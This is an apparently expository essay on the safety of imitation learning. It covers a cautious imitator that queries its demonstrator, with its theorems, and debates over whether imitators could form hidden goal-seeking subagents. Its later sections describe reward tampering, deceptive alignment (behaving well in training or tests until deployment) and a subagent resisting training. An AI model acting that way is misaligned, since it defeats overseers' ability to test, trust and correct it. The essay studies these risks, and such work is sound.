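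The finished algorithm doesn't fit either label, because half of its main loss fine-tunes the model on the better of two samples, and the other half is an RL update that penalises the model when its output is worse than both. Google used the algorithm on several of its open Gemma models.

Selection can also happen outside the network. A firm could leave its clerk-imitator unchanged, have it draft sixteen replies to each letter, and use a separate program to send the one with the highest score. The network would still be an imitator, but the firm would be using best-of-16 selection. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* covers methods that fine-tune a model to work well with such a selector, which teach the model to mix its best responses with more varied ones. The test therefore has to cover the whole system, including whatever picks among the outputs.

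### The distinction in law

Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict the spread of long-term planning agents, and they worry that the effort will stall if the same rules also burden safer algorithms. Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed such restrictions in *Science* in 2024. Their proposal would bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them, according to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow.

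In September 2024, the host of a Center for AI Policy podcast read Cohen their definition of a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen called RL agents with long horizons the central example. He added that some agents that meet the definition would be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to build them.

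Regulators would have to apply this definition mainly by examining the record of how a system was trained, because Cohen does not trust tests of behaviour here. An agent that recognises a test has reason to behave well until someone deploys it, and he expects methods for tricking agents to work for years and then fail.

Behaviour cloning, base models and fine-tuning on human answers fall outside the definition because none of them ranks one plan above another. Cohen would exempt systems that are "basically like pure human imitations". Chatbots trained with RLHF are harder to classify. He described them as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. Some RL systems also fall outside the definition. Cohen's agent in the sealed room, for example, uses RL but has a short horizon.

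Adversarial imitation might technically meet the definition if it scored resemblance to the clerk over months, since resembling the clerk is also a goal. Counting it seems stricter than the law's purpose requires, unless the agent could gain access to the discriminator. A score-conditioned model comes close to meeting the definition when its target is a long-run total.

For repeated best-of-n, the answer depends on what the grader measures. If it checks exam answers, no long-term goal is involved. But suppose the model writes business plans, and the grader scores each by the profit it expects over ten years. After ten rounds, each plan the system produces is equivalent to the grader's top choice from a million candidates. That looks like a long-term planning agent. A lab could still say that it had only ever fine-tuned an imitator, and the word "designed" in the definition gives it some room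 to argue this.

The proxies Cohen suggests would not settle such a case. He mentions thresholds on training computation as a rough way to exempt systems too small to be dangerous. But ten rounds of best-of-4 need only about 40 samples per prompt, while equally strong selection directly from the original model would need over a million, so repeated selection can be strong while adding relatively little computation. An inspector would learn more from records of who or what produced each training example, whether a score decided which examples were kept, how many times the developer repeated the selection, and what period the score covered.

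An exemption for imitators would also have to deal with later retraining. Cohen accepted that predicting people well may take more ability than people have, and that retraining an imitator towards another objective might bring out that ability, though he was unsure how easy this would be. If it is easy, anyone with an exempt imitator's parameters may need only a grader and a few rounds of fine-tuning to turn it into a system the law was meant to prevent.

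## An imitator that asks its demonstrator when unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that can consult its demonstrator while it works, unlike one trained on finished records. At every step it either acts by itself or queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action, and the imitator learns from that choice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that queries become rarer over time and that events the demonstrator would almost never have caused remain unlikely.

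Earlier proofs about imitation covered tasks that restart, as when a driving program gets a fresh car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues wanted a result for an agent that can't start over. Their example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients will want. Their imitator therefore has no separate training phase. It starts out knowing nothing about its demonstrator, asks it for help often at first, and gradually moves to acting alone. It only has to learn how the demonstrator behaves, so the proofs assume nothing about the environment. The demonstrator may act at random and respond to anything in the history.

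This learner has no reward, and its outputs are not selected by score. It learns only by giving more weight to hypotheses that predicted the demonstrator's choices well.

### How it chooses an action

At each step the history records who chose the action, what the action was, and what the imitator observed next. The imitator begins with a list of demonstrator models, each a hypothesis about the demonstrator's policy. The list may be infinite as long as it is countable, so that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every model π has a prior weight w(π) above 0, and the weights sum to 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest, for example, listing all programs that compute a policy in linear time and halving the weight for each extra bit of program length.

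Bayes' rule then updates the weights after each query:

posterior weight of π ∝ w(π) × the product, over all past queries, of the probability π gave to the demonstrator's choice

The weights don't change on steps where the imitator acts alone, because those steps carry no information about the demonstrator. Three calculations determine the next action.

1. Rank the models by posterior weight. Keep the nth model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of models 1 to n, where α is a small number that the designers choose. The models that remain are the top set. The nth model can hold at most 1/n of that combined weight, so the top set never has more than 1/α members.
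2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. The imitator takes the action by itself with that probability.
3. Add up these minimums. They usually come to less than 1, and the remainder, θ, is the probability of a query.

Suppose an invoice arrives from an unknown supplier and the only actions are to telephone the supplier or pay at once. A careful model of the clerk gives telephoning a probability of 0.7, and a hasty model gives it 0.2. The clerk behaves as the careful model predicts. Each model has a weight of 0.5 and α is 0.1, so both are in the top set.

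| | Telephone | Pay at once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model (the clerk's true policy) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Hasty model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Imitator acts by itself (the minimum) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Imitator queries and the clerk chooses | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Overall probability of the action | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

If the imitator queries and the clerk telephones, the careful model's weight rises to 0.78 and the hasty model's falls to 0.22. Both stay in the top set, so the query probability is still 0.5 on the next such invoice. A second telephone call cuts the hasty model's weight to 0.075, which is below α, so that model drops out of the top set. The minimums are now 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1, so the imitator never asks again.

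The imitator can also eliminate the correct model. With probability 0.3³, or 0.027, the clerk pays at once at each of the first three queries. The careful model's weight then falls to 0.05 and the imitator drops it, so the imitator pays at once 80% of the time and never finds out that this is a mistake. A smaller α makes this less likely but requires more queries. With α at 0.001, the clerk would have to pay at once eight times in a row (about 7 chances in 100,000) to eliminate the careful model this way, but eliminating the hasty one would also take six telephone calls in a row.

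### Why it does not exceed the demonstrator

Let d(a) be the probability that the clerk takes action a in the present situation. If the clerk's true policy is in the top set, then the imitator takes the minimum over numbers that include d(a), so the minimum cannot be larger than d(a). The imitator is then never more likely to take an action by itself than the clerk is to take it.

The clerk may also take the action after a query, which adds θ × d(a). In total:

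probability of a ≤ (1 + θ) × d(a)

The case in the table reaches this limit. The clerk pays at once with probability 0.3, θ is 0.5, and the overall probability is 0.45. The limit is never more than double the clerk's own probability, and it approaches that probability as queries become rare.

An imitator that averaged its models would have no such limit. Suppose a model with 1% of the posterior weight predicts that the clerk will edit the file of grades today, which the clerk would never do. An averaging imitator edits the file with probability 0.01. The cautious imitator edits it with probability 0, because the true policy is in the top set and gives that act probability 0. This protection extends to models that predict well for a long time in order to do harm later, though they raise other difficulties.

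### The five theorems

All the theorems assume realizability, which here means that the clerk's true policy is one of the models on the list. Let w be its prior weight and |A| the number of possible actions. The same quantity appears in four of the five bounds:

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Theorem 1 limits querying. If θₜ is the query probability at step t, then

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ s.

An infinite sum of cubes can be finite only if the query probability shrinks towards 0, but the imitator may still query forever. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and the number would keep growing. To get the cube, Cohen and colleagues first bound the squared disagreement between top models on data that the imitator observes, which supplies two factors of θₜ. The third factor arises because the imitator sees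 the clerk's choice only when it queries, which happens with probability θₜ at each step.

Theorem 2 concerns the risk of losing the true policy:

P(the true policy stays in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w.

The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true policy's weight never increases on average. In the invoice example, this inverse starts at 2. After one query, it is 1.29 with probability 0.7 and 3.67 with probability 0.3, an average of 2. A non-negative quantity that starts at 2 and does not grow on average has at most a 0.2 chance of ever reaching 10. The weight falls to α when its inverse reaches 10, so the chance of ever losing the careful model is also at most 0.2.

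Theorem 3 shows that the imitator's own choices converge to the clerk's. Let E be the event that the true policy always stays in the top set, and let mₜ(a) be the minimum for action a at step t. Then

E[Σₜ (Σₐ |mₜ(a) − dₜ(a)|)³ given E] ≤ s ÷ (1 − α/w).

This follows from Theorem 1. Each minimum is at most the clerk's probability, and the clerk's probabilities sum to 1, so the total gap is θ. In the table, the gap is 0.5 for telephoning and 0 for paying, and θ is 0.5.

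Theorems 4 and 5 compare whole courses of events and also require a condition Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The environment and the clerk must respond to an action in the same way whether the clerk or the imitator chose it.

Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence between what happens in the first t steps with the imitator running and what would have happened with the clerk acting throughout. Given E, it is at most

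s^⅓ × t^⅔ ÷ (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

The bound divided by t shrinks to 0, but the bound itself grows without limit. In a comment on Cohen's forum post announcing the work, Paul Christiano asked how much training data would bring the divergence close to zero. Cohen replied that no amount of data would make his bound approach zero. The direction of the divergence is useful because it is large when the imitator often does things the clerk would hardly ever do, but can stay small when the imitator omits things the clerk would do.

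Theorem 5 turns this into a bound on single events. Let B be any event in the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the clerk had acted throughout. Writing K for (t² × s)^⅓ and z for K ÷ (3p^⅓), one can arrange the bound as

P(B happens with the imitator running, and E holds) ≤ [ (K/3) ÷ (ln z − ln ln(1 + z)) ]³.

For very small p, the bound is roughly (K ÷ ln(1/p))³, so it falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer under the clerk.

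Cohen and colleagues emphasise that, unlike earlier work, the theorem does not assume a worst possible loss. They argue that people tolerate outcomes with a one-in-ten chance but keep devastating ones below 1%. So a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry people much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. A learner that keeps rare events rare avoids the more worrying kind of rise, even if nobody can say how bad those events would be.

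### Tampering with rewards as an unlikely event

In the office example, B could be the event that, within the first t letters, the file holding the manager's grades changes without the manager's consent. Theorem 5 applies to what the imitator does, whatever goes on inside the models that predict the clerk, whereas the argument that an imitator has no reward supported only a claim about its objective. The probability of tampering is at most the bound above plus α/w, which accounts for the chance that the true policy drops out of the top set.

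The theorem gives no protection if the clerk is dishonest, because tampering is then not an unlikely event.

For tampering that takes a single action, the per-step limit gives a stronger result than Theorem 5. If the clerk would change the grades with probability at most one in a million in every situation the imitator could reach, the imitator does so with probability at most two in a million per letter. Over 10,000 letters, the imitator's total is at most 2% plus α/w, compared with about 1% for the clerk. The condition is demanding because the clerk must be that honest in unfamiliar situations as well as ordinary ones, but the calculation assumes nothing about the number of queries.

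Theorem 5 is needed for outcomes that take many steps, such as gradually persuading a manager to hand over a password. The limit of 1 + θ applies at each step, and the factors multiply. With θ at 0.1, a hundred steps could multiply the probability of a particular sequence of events by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Limiting this growth requires a bound on the total number of queries, and that bound is the weakest part of the result.

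### A travel agency with three clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a small simulated problem. The demonstrator works at a travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, she sends her colleagues four yes-or-no requirements: whether it should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. She knows roughly what each client wants but could not write down the probabilities she uses.

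In the simulation, each client's taste consists of four probabilities of "yes", each equal to 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A demonstrator model is a list of twelve of these probabilities, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models. At each step, the first client asks for a restaurant with probability 1/4, and each of the other two asks with probability 1/16. Otherwise nobody asks, and every model predicts that the demonstrator does nothing.

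A client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other taste as under the client's own. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after the first recommended restaurant without one.

Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator 20 times for 32,768 steps each, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. It averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, or a query on about 1.5% of steps, and no client quit. Someone asks for a restaurant on three steps in eight, so the demonstrator answered about 4% of the requests.

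At step 1,000 of one run, the imitator would still query on 63% of the second client's requests, although the demonstrator had already answered 44 requests from that client and one taste held more than 99.999% of the reported weight. That taste gives a probability of 0.22 to a restaurant with a Michelin star, a photogenic look and neither of the other features. Another taste, with a weight of about one in four million, gives it 0.11, so the imitator uses the lower value. These minimums sum to about 0.37 across all possible restaurants, and the imitator queries the rest of the time.

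These results show that the method can work with a useful number of queries when the list of models is small and includes the true model. They are weaker evidence that the minimum rule kept the clients, because the example doesn't include a less cautious imitator for comparison.

### How loose the bounds are

The theorems should limit what can happen at the travel agency, so one can check them against it. There are 17 possible actions (sixteen combinations of requirements, and doing nothing). The reported weights fit equal prior weights for all the models, so w is 1/531,441. This gives

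s = 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰.

| Theorem | Bound at the travel agency | Does it rule anything out? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of cubed query probabilities at most 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ | No, the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 |
| 2 | Chance of losing the true policy at most 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ | Yes |
| 3 | Sum of cubed gaps at most 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ | No |
| 4 | KL divergence at most 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | No, each step adds at most 1 |
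| 5 | Below 1 only if the event's probability p is under about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹) | No, except for impossible events |

The threshold for Theorem 5 is e^(−K), where K, the cube root of t² × s, is about 6.2 × 10¹⁹. No possible event at the travel agency is that unlikely. Even the rarest sequence of requests and recommendations the demonstrator could produce in 32,768 steps has a probability of about e^(−235,000). For events the demonstrator could never cause, the per-step limit already gives a probability of 0 while the true policy is in the top set.

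K is also Theorem 1's upper bound on the expected number of queries in t steps, which is why it sets the threshold. If the imitator queries that much, the factors of 1 + θ could multiply to about e^K. This bound restricts the number of queries only once t exceeds s, which takes more than 10⁵⁰ steps.

The choice of α accounts for much, but not all, of this. Theorem 2 requires α to be below w, and if α is a fixed fraction of w, s grows as the fourth power of 1/w. Even if α equaled w, in which case Theorem 2 would give no guarantee, s would be about 3 × 10²⁵.

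Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether anyone can improve it. They propose starting with a long run of consecutive queries, then treating the resulting weights as the prior. Suppose this raises the weight of the true policy to a half. Setting α to 0.005 then gives a 1% chance of losing the true policy and an s of about 8 billion. That is a large improvement, but over 32,768 further steps, Theorem 5 would still apply only to events rarer than about e^(−2,000,000).

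Some dependence on the prior weight w is unavoidable. In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case with N models, one of them right, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the others, a single wrong model predicts the wrong action and the rest predict correctly. The learner sees one model disagreeing with the others every time, so it has to query on all N decisions. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano guessed that w for a real person is below 2 to the power −10¹⁴.

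Cohen accepted the example and said that his own bound was worse than 1/w, but he called the situation "pretty preposterous" in practice. He expects at least half the models that start with more weight than the truth to predict something other than a given paragraph of text. The first observations would then eliminate many models at once, and the number of queries would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Nobody in the discussion proved that models would keep being eliminated at this rate for long enough. The travel agency results are consistent with Cohen's view, since a few hundred queries per run were enough to deal with half a million models.

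### What the guarantees require

Realizability is the strongest requirement. In theory it is easy to satisfy, because the list could include every program of a certain kind, and Cohen points out in his 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that an imitator can be bigger than the person it models. But a list broad enough to contain a real clerk gives that clerk a tiny prior weight, and the bounds worsen with the fourth power of that weight's inverse. Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is infeasible in many settings, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person.

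If the true policy is not on the imitator's list of models, the derivation of the per-step limit fails at its first line. Suppose the clerk would never edit the grades, but every model on the list gives editing a probability of at least one in a thousand, perhaps because the models learned general human habits. The minimum is then at least one in a thousand, and the imitator edits the grades about that often without asking anyone. Cohen and colleagues think it is plausible that an imitator will keep bad events unlikely if the best approximation to the demonstrator also keeps them unlikely, but they have not proved it.

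The second requirement is a good value of α. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude below w, which designers can only estimate. They offer no general way to do this. Koen Holtman, another commenter on the post, gave an example in which α is too large. With 10 billion equally weighted models and α at 10⁻⁴, the top set has room for only 10,000, and ties are ordered arbitrarily. The true policy would therefore have a one-in-a-million chance of starting in the top set. With α at 10⁻¹¹, all 10 billion models start in the top set. Holtman concluded that α has to be below 1 divided by the number of models, which is the same as being below w when all the prior weights are equal.

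In an office, fairness can fail for ordinary reasons. A supplier might take a phone call from the clerk more seriously than one from a program, or the clerk might grow careless because the software does most of the work. Cohen and colleagues argue that if the world treats identical actions differently depending on who chose them, it is unclear what imitation achieves. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who had published on similar methods, warned that a person's action and an AI's matching action are physically different events, and that something might exploit the difference.

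The demonstrator also has to stay available because training never ends, which Cohen and colleagues call the "obvious downside". The imitator can send a query at any time, and its safety depends on a competent answer whenever the models disagree.

Computation is another obstacle. The travel agency needs little computation, since the twelve probabilities are independent and 36 numbers represent all the weights. In general, the imitator has to evaluate every model in the top set at every step, and with α at 10⁻¹⁴ there could be 100 trillion of them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, objected that with any realistic amount of computing power, developers would rather train one network by gradient descent than update a huge population of models.

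Kosoy suggested approximating the top set by training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave very similarly, so they may agree even when all of them are wrong. Taking the minimum probability across ten networks gives no protection if all ten give the same bad action a high probability. Cohen granted that the networks' errors may be correlated and said he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

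### Later work on asking and abstaining

In the same discussion, Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer queries but makes stronger assumptions: the demonstrator is deterministic, there are two actions, harmful models have a combined prior weight of at most ε, and the true model has a weight of at least δ. The learner acts alone only if the weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts the other action. The harmful models' weight is therefore never enough to change which action the learner takes alone. Each early query removes about half the remaining weight, and each later one removes at least one model, so the learner makes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries. With ε at 1% and δ at one in a million, that is about 10,000 queries. The estimate depends on how much of the prior is harmful, which does not appear in the bound in Theorem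 1.

Other work studies learners that ask for help without aiming to copy the helper exactly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs together. It proves that in general any algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that a standard online learner could learn, the query rate and the learner's regret (its shortfall against the benchmark) can both approach 0. The negative result suggests that some assumption about the demonstrator is needed, even if realizability with a known prior weight is stronger than necessary.

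*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments with infinitely many states, where some mistakes are permanent. The learner asks a mentor for help and transfers what it learns between similar states, and both its regret and its number of queries grow more slowly than the number of steps. Like Cohen and colleagues' method, it does not need resets. But this agent is supposed to obtain a high reward, so the argument that an imitator has no reward to seize does not apply to it.

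Work on generating text and images safely uses a rule similar to the minimum rule. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) starts with k generative models, of which some number s are safe, without assuming that anyone knows which. Its algorithm draws an output from the average of all k models and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. If R attempts all fail, the system abstains. With s and R both equal to 1, the careful and hasty models would yield telephoning with probability 0.2, paying at once with probability 0.3, and abstention with probability 0.5. These probabilities match the imitator's, except that the imitator queries the demonstrator where this system abstains. Larger values of R reduce abstention but increase risk.

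*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) develops the method so that it never abstains, partly by tracking acceptance probabilities after failed attempts. That may suit a service that has to return an answer. An office imitator has more reason to abstain, because the clerk can answer in its place and each of the clerk's answers improves the imitator's models.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) also uses the top set, but to judge whether a proposed action would do harm. Each model is now a hypothesis about the world, and the method takes the highest probability of harm that any top model gives. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ this figure is never below the true probability of harm. The reasoning mirrors that of the minimum rule, but the method takes a maximum to avoid underestimating a danger.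 *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses the cautious imitator itself to restrain an agent trained by RL.

Practical imitation learners that decide when to ask still tend to work in episodes. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), for example, the learner chooses when to query an expert and updates its policy after each episode. Training stops when the learner reaches a limit on queries or steps, and after that it has no expert to ask when it meets something unfamiliar.

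## Could a goal-seeking subagent form inside an imitator?

The guarantees for an imitator that asks its demonstrator hold whatever goes on inside its models, but developers of large systems train a single network by gradient descent. That network might contain a subagent, a process that pursues a goal of its own. Researchers also call this a mesa-optimiser or inner optimiser, because one search procedure, training, has produced another. A subagent could work towards a high number in the manager's file even if the network was trained without reward.

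Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has given two arguments for expecting a goal-seeking subagent to form inside a good enough imitator. Others have adapted a third from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Cohen and Hutter reject all three.

### A process that decides what to think about

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) responds to people who proposed an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions and so would need no goals. He argues that the AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to learn, choose one answer from an enormous number of possible ones, and improve its own code. He points out that someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel they are pursuing a goal, but the answer depended on a highly optimised brain and watch.

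Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for imitators:

1. Imitating a person means predicting what that person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what thoughts to think.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are best served by first gaining control over humanity and its resources.
5. The process that makes the decisions will recognise this and act on it.

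They contest the last two steps, but accepting the third may already concede too much. An experienced clerk looks first at the supplier's name out of habit, without weighing consequences. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, similarly computes where to attend using weights fixed in training. The optimisation that Yudkowsky says must exist somewhere could all have happened before the network runs. His oracle also gathers information and rewrites its own code, which an imitator trained on finished records does not do.

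If a goal-seeking subagent did form, it would need a model of the consequences of its choices, and Cohen and Hutter describe two candidates. In Model N, the subagent's choice affects the rest of the network's calculation, which yields a prediction, and nothing after that matters. In Model M, the choice also changes the state of a computer on Earth, which may have further effects on the world. Both models fit the subagent's whole past, because engineers build computers so that a calculation doesn't affect the outside world until it finishes. Model N is simpler, so the subagent should rely on it, and Model N doesn't include any humans to take control of.

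Hardware does sometimes leak. For example, repeatedly reading one row of memory can flip bits in the next row. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 essay on goal-seeking processes that arise in training, lists such attacks as a separate danger. Cohen and Hutter answer that before the first leak, the subagent has seen nothing that would give it a reason to look for one.

A better objection is that an imitator must understand Earth in order to predict people, and Earth includes the computer it runs on, so Model M requires no added complexity. Cohen and Hutter reply that a subagent using Model N may understand Earth equally well. Model M adds an account of how each of the subagent's possible choices would change Earth, including the choices it will not make. A description of Earth as it is contains only the choice the subagent actually makes. To compare options, the model has to change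 the state of one computer in that description to match each option, then work out how the rest of Earth would change. Linking choices to the computer's state in this way always adds some complexity.

They don't estimate how many more bits it takes to specify Model M than Model N. If it took 20 more, a learner that halves a model's weight for each extra bit would give Model M about a millionth of Model N's weight.

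The size of the penalty hardly matters for this subagent because its goal is so narrow. If the clerk telephoned and the network gives telephoning a probability of 0.7, the most the subagent can gain is the remaining loss of about 0.36. The call is already on record and the prediction is due in a fraction of a second, so power over the outside world would not help. Cohen and Hutter make this point only in passing, but it is arguably the stronger half of their reply for imitators trained on finished records.

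### A planner inside a simulated person

Yudkowsky made a different argument in a January 2023 post, which Cohen and Hutter quote. He wrote that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must have that reasoning ability somewhere inside it. The argument for danger also includes the claim that this planning routine will probably discover that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its ends, and will then gain that control.

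Cohen and Hutter first distinguish human planning, which is fairly good and a little lazy, from planning that would use every resource in reach. An imitator needs only human planning to predict people, because no person plans so exhaustively and simulating such planning would not improve its predictions.

Their other reply is that a planning routine only returns a plan. It takes a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do. Given the goal of manufacturing computers and the keys of a keyboard as its actions, it might return the keystrokes that would send the right emails and move the right money, but no computers would be made unless something pressed those keys. A plan would carry itself out only if the available actions were writing values into the memory cells where the routine puts its output. Simulating a clerk never requires giving the routine those actions,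 because clerks do not plan over the memory of the machine that predicts them.

This works well against a routine that breaks out from inside the network, but it doesn't cover the routine's ordinary output. The office assistant does what it predicts the clerk would do. If the network simulates the clerk planning to placate a supplier, and the first step is a telephone call, the software makes the call. If the simulated clerk is scheming for a bonus by splitting one letter into two, the software carries out that plan as well.

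So an imitator can contain a planner, even one that works for a reward. But the argument gives no reason to expect that planner to plan much better than the clerk or to pursue goals the clerk didn't have. Language models seem to fit this description so far. The easy way to get a plan from a base model is to have it continue a text by someone who plans.

### Copying someone who is learning

Imitation most clearly produces a reward-driven process when the demonstrators are themselves learning from reward. Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced algorithm distillation in 2022. They let RL agents learn many simulated tasks and recorded each agent's actions and rewards in order over its whole learning history, including early failures. They then trained a transformer to predict each next action from the history so far, which is behaviour cloning with a long memory. On new tasks, the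 transformer's choices improved as rewards accumulated in its input, although its weights no longer changed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. The transformer also needed less experience than the algorithm it had copied.

A prediction loss is enough to favour a network that reads rewards and acts on them. Suppose software agents choose between two wordings of a payment reminder and receive 1 if the customer pays on time and 0 otherwise. They send the same wording again after a 1 and switch after a 0. If half of all reminders succeed, an imitator that ignores the rewards can only guess whether an agent will switch, for a loss of 0.69 per choice. An imitator that looks up the last reward predicts every choice, for a loss of 0.

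If this imitator is given a new customer who pays on time 80% of the time after the first wording and 30% of the time after the second, it will send the first wording about 78% of the time. It will average 0.69 on-time payments per reminder, compared with 0.55 for choosing at random.

Now the imitator gets a third option that never appeared in the records. It can mark the invoice as paid in the file that supplies the reward, which always brings a 1. If the imitator has learned the general rule, so that after a 0 it picks one of the other options at random, then starting from the first wording it will send about eight reminders on average before it marks the file. After that it will never do anything else. This happens even though the training loss contained no reward and the records contained no tampering.

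The imitator in this example is perfectly faithful, since the agents it copied would have ended up doing the same thing. An imitator can be expected to tamper about as often as its demonstrators would in its situation, which may be far more often than they did in the recorded demonstrations.

The copied process also inherits the demonstrators' limits. The switching rule uses only the previous step and does not plan ahead, so it would never accept three days of zero reward in order to reprogram the manager's keyboard. It finds the file only by chance. This limit would not apply to an imitator of agents that planned over months. The designers chose learners as demonstrators and put the rewards in the input, so the process was neither accidental nor hidden, and it cannot work without those rewards.

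A base model imitates people, and some of what people write shows them learning from feedback, as when a programmer edits code until the tests pass. We should therefore expect base models to follow reward to some extent within a context, presumably in the same ways and about as strongly as people do. We can't determine the extent from small simulated tasks.

### Playing along until deployment

A subagent that conceals itself would be harder to deal with. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes deceptive alignment, in which a trained system behaves as its trainers want during training because this protects its own, different goal.

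Cohen and Hutter work out what the idea would mean for an imitator. Two networks might fit the clerk's records equally well. One takes in the situation, simulates how the clerk might respond and outputs the probabilities. The other contains a subagent with an unrelated goal, such as a high number in the manager's file, and three beliefs:

- it lives in a program running on a machine on Earth;
- its outputs during training affect how training will change it;
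- its outputs after deployment will affect the outside world.

During training, the subagent allows the network to imitate the clerk well so that training does not change the subagent's goal. After deployment, it pursues the number. The two networks cannot be distinguished by checking them against the records.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper's examples are all agents trained by a form of RL, and that the paper claims only that deceptive alignment might happen. They add that Hubinger thinks the argument covers every kind of machine learning, but they hold that applying a conclusion about one algorithm to another requires its own argument.

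*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* objects to this kind of reply. Its author had met someone who thought the problem applied to systems rewarded for pursuing goals but not to networks like GPT that only predict. According to the essay, the stories in the 2019 paper only illustrate the problem, which is that nobody has an argument ruling out misaligned inner optimisers where one might expect to have one. Ruling out one story doesn't supply that argument.

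Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Cohen and Hutter place it on anyone who predicts extinction, while the essay places it on anyone who promises safety. The essay's standard is the right one for the claim that an imitator has no motive to seize reward, because anyone who makes that claim is promising that the network contains no such motive.

Hubinger is less critical of imitation than this dispute might suggest. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) prefer predicting people to imitating them, but say that imitation would have many of the same safety benefits. Their basic objection is that there is no reason to expect an imitator to become more capable than the people it copies.

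Cohen and Hutter mainly reply that the three beliefs are not natural for a subagent. A subagent exists only because it helps the network predict, and for that it needs to understand one calculation. Its world need not continue after the calculation ends and training adjusts the parameters. People find it hard to imagine an agent that doesn't believe its world persists, because their own world does. The subagent also needs no view about which part of the world it is. Existing planning programs choose well without one, and no observation could establish one, because physics does not determine what counts as "it".

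One weakness of the reply is that a subagent that consistently maximises something in the outside world would play along with the imitation task even if it saw only a one-in-a-million chance that its outputs could affect that thing. If they can't, it loses nothing by playing along, and if they can, playing along preserves its chance to do so. This holds however small the probability is, so the simplicity of the rival model would not stop the subagent.

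The question is then less about what the subagent believes than about why training to predict the next action would produce a process that cares about anything beyond that action. This could happen by accident, or the process could copy the drives of people, who mostly care about things beyond the next sentence. But a drive copied this way belongs to a simulated writer, and would ordinarily affect only the network's predictions of what that writer will do.

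### Can a subagent protect itself from training?

Cohen and Hutter also argue that if a deceptive subagent did form, training would destroy it. The network must contain a part that works out what the clerk would do, which they call the subimitator. During training, the subagent's only useful job is the trivial one of starting the subimitator and approving its output. Any preference for simpler networks would therefore replace the subagent with a constant "yes". Even without that preference, its parameters would be more useful doing something else, such as spotting exceptions.

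According to this argument, the subagent can't resist training because it has only two real choices, to approve the imitation fully or not. If it doesn't approve, the loss rises and training changes the subagent. If it does approve, it has no other choice left that could control the update. The update has one component for each of the subagent's parameters, and the chance that every component is zero is tiny, so training would almost certainly change the subagent in this case too.

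To test this with a simple gate, suppose the subagent passes a share *g* of the probability to the imitation and keeps 1 − *g* for an act the clerk never commits. This adds −ln *g* to the loss on every record. If the network computes *g* as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*b*)), where *b* is a parameter, gradient descent pushes *b* up with strength 1 − *g*. When *g* is 0.999, the push is 0.001, and it weakens as *g* approaches 1. With a step size of 0.1, training on a million records reduces the diverted share from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred thousand.

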